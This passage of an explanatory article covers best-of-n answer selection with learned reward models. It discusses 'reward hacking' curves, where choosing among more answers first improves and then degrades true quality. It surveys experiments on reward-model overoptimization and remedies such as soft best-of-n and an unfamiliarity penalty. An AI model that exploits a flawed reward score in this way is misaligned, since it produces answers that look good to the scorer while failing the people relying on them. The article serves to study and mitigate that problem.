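They call the rise and fall *reward hacking* and use *hacking threshold* for the point where quality peaks. The last row shows immediate decline, where any selection makes the answers worse.

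Quality can also decline immediately under weaker conditions than the table suggests, because in practice n starts at one. In the second of Wahi's two cases, quality rises with the score except at the very top of the ranking. But half of all answers are at the top, so quality falls as soon as the user asks for a second answer.

The four shapes also don't cover every case, although Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can turn at most once. Suppose that the lowest-scoring 50% of answers are good, the next 30% are bad, the next 19% are good and the top 1% are bad. The chance of choosing a good answer is 69% with one answer, 58% with three, 82% with 16 and 37% with a hundred, so the curve turns twice. Someone who stopped because results got worse with two or three answers would miss the improvement at 16. The four shapes do cover every case in which quality changes direction at most once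 along the ranking.

### What experiments have measured

To measure these curves, researchers need the true quality of every answer, including the ones that lose. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to select answers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that true reward, as measured by the gold model, first rose in proportion to the square root of the distance from ordinary sampling and then declined.

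The square root of the distance is 0.80 for four answers, 1.35 for 16 and 2.29 for 512. On the rising part of the curve, four answers would therefore bring about 59% of the gain from 16, and about a third of the gain from 512 if no decline set in first. The rule describes only the shape of the curve, and the size of the gain depends on the reward model and how much the answers vary.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained have 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts, then tested the reward models on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each.

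With that many answers, they didn't have to rely on a few random batches. If someone sorts N answers by score, the answer in position i from the bottom wins in every batch that combines it with n − 1 lower-scoring answers. Its chance of winning is therefore:

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's true quality by this probability gives the average result over all possible batches of size n. Anyone with an archive of answers that have scores and reliable quality ratings could use the same calculation to choose n.

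For each reward model, the researchers recorded the highest true reward at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, this peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. That formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to determine from this experiment which of the two is right. Under either formula, the returns to more data diminish steeply. The pattern persisted when random errors reversed about a third of the preferences.

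They also proved a limit for an idealized case with normally distributed true values. If s is the spread, K the distance from ordinary sampling and p the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain is at most:

s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term limits the gain according to the amount of selection, and the second according to the amount of data. With four answers, the selection limit is 1.13s, or 11.3 points for the editor's drafts. A perfect judge would gain 10.3 points, and the judge with a noise of 10 gained 7.3.

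M comparisons contain at most 2M answers, so the training data contains at most 2pM answers suited to the prompt, on average. When choosing among four answers, the data limit is the tighter one only if 2pM is below about 0.9. That threshold rises to about 5 for 16 answers and about 3,000 for 8,192. In this idealized model, a reward model needs far less relevant data to choose from a handful of answers than to search through thousands. Real training uses data less efficiently, so these thresholds are minimums.

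Aouad and colleagues show true reward at each n only as curves, with no printed values for n from 2 to 16. They measure true reward with a gold model that is also a reward model, so the experiment can't detect a flaw that the gold model and the smaller models share. If all of them overrated long answers, choosing longer answers would look like an improvement.

Problems with a definite answer avoid this weakness. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small model, with 3 billion parameters, answer grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. A reward model chose one of n answers to each problem, with n ranging from 1 to 512. Accuracy, the share of chosen answers that were correct, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning problems, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%.

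We can't tell from these figures how well a learned score chooses among a handful of answers. Yu and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers, but they plotted the results without giving the values or the number of answers at which accuracy peaked. The experiment shows that a learned score can do great harm in a large search, and that some smaller number of answers works better.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a score with a flaw they controlled. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. When the flaw affected the top 5%, it became harmful when choosing among around 50 answers. At that size and above, a gentler selection method gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. This fits the chance that a batch contains at least one answer from the top 5%, which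 is 92% for a batch of 50 but only 19% for a batch of four.

### Selecting less sharply

The gentler method is *soft best-of-n*, which chooses among the n answers at random but favors higher scores. The probability of choosing an answer with score V is proportional to e^(λV). If λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

Ordinary best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a small lead counts as much as a large one. In Gans's example, the poor answer scores just 0.02 above the good one, while the good one scores 0.14 above the fair one. Soft selection can give little weight to the small lead and still strongly favor the good answer over the fair one. With four answers, soft selection at λ = 28 raises average quality only slightly, from 0.844 to about 0.853. With a very large number of answers, average quality approaches 0.86 under soft selection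 but falls toward 0.4 under ordinary best-of-n.

This works only because the flaw gives the poor answer a narrow lead. If its score were 0.90, soft selection would favor it strongly. Choosing λ also requires some knowledge of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues designed a program, HedgeTune, that finds the best n or λ from a sample of answers with both scores and true rewards. They suggest that a more expensive reward model or AI judge could supply the true rewards, but this would not correct any flaws it shares with the model that produced the scores.

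They also proposed *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of answers. Under their assumptions, its distance from ordinary sampling is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for a given average score. This result is only about the reward model's score, so it doesn't protect against a reward model that overrates the wrong answers.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to lower the scores of answers that the reward model probably can't judge well. Yu and colleagues call their version *caution*. It is based on the idea that a reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those in its training data.

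1. Collect typical answers from the language model.
2. Record the reward model's internal representation of each answer, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict those numbers from the answer.
4. For each new answer, measure the squared error of the network's prediction.
5. Subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's score, and choose the highest result.

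The second network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for unusual ones, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar answer. The penalty can be built without human ratings.

One GSM8K problem shows the effect. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's amount and David's. The correct answer is 100 pounds. One long, neatly numbered answer calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

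The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each method, first at its best n and then at n = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K, not on the other two tests.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
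| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, the best method didn't use the reward model's score and chose the most familiar answer instead. The score was evidently a poor guide to those problems, and adding a penalty only partly made up for this.

Formatting explains some of the benefit. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems contained the right number, but not always in the required format, and that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers. A program that checked the format directly might achieve part of the improvement with less computation.

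A larger second network predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because it also predicted them well for unusual answers. When the researchers used a randomly initialized network as the target, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%.

They also proved that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where the reward model correctly measures the features that determine quality but also responds to irrelevant ones. The penalty's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least as fast as √(log n). But if the irrelevant features vary independently of quality, this is the earlier case of random normal errors, where ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving as n grows. So the proof supports the penalty but doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the experiments.

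### How a penalty differs from shrinkage

Shrinkage estimates an option's expected true value, so it raises low noisy scores and lowers high ones toward the average, while a penalty always lowers the score. If drafts average 50 with a spread of 10, and a judge with a noise of 20 gives one draft a 30, shrinkage raises the estimate to 46, while a penalty equal to the noise lowers it to 10.

The two methods can also choose different drafts. Suppose one draft scores 50 with a noise of 20, and another scores 48 with a noise of 5.

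| Draft | After shrinkage | After a penalty equal to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Score 50, noise 20 | 50.0 | 30 |
| Score 48, noise 5 | 48.4 | 43 |

Shrinkage selects the first draft, which has the higher expected value if the prior and the noise figures are right. The penalty selects the second, which has an expected value 1.6 points lower but a more predictable result. An editor might accept that tradeoff if a very bad draft would do serious harm.

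Shrinkage corrects only the errors its user has modeled. If the editor assumes that all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps their order, so in Gans's example the poor answer would still win whenever it appeared. A penalty would only have to lower the poor answer's score by 0.02 more than the good answer's. If it did so without pushing the poor answer below the fair one, average quality would rise from 0.844 to 0.878 with four answers, and from 0.76 to 0.90 with 16.

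Caution measures how unusual an answer is, not the size or direction of the scoring error, and an unusual answer may be excellent. If the rare answer in the example had a true quality of 1.0 instead of 0.4, the same penalty would lower average quality from 0.890 to 0.884 with four answers and from 0.93 to 0.90 with 16. The method depends on rare answers with high scores usually being mistakes, which is more plausible for routine arithmetic than for a task where originality matters.

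Disagreement between several reward models can also indicate uncertainty. To be safer, a program might then select an answer that all of them rate fairly well over one that a single model rates very highly. Wahi warns that a panel of judges can all be biased toward long answers or familiar phrases, in which case they will all make the same mistake.

Caution also offers little protection against common flaws, because the second network learns to treat common answers as typical. If half of a model's answers are worthless and the reward model overrates them, the penalty will leave them at the top. Common flaws do the most harm when the choice is among only a few answers, but they are also the easiest to find by reading. Someone who reads 20 random answers has a 99% chance of seeing a flaw that affects a fifth of all answers, but only a 33% chance of seeing one that affects 2%.
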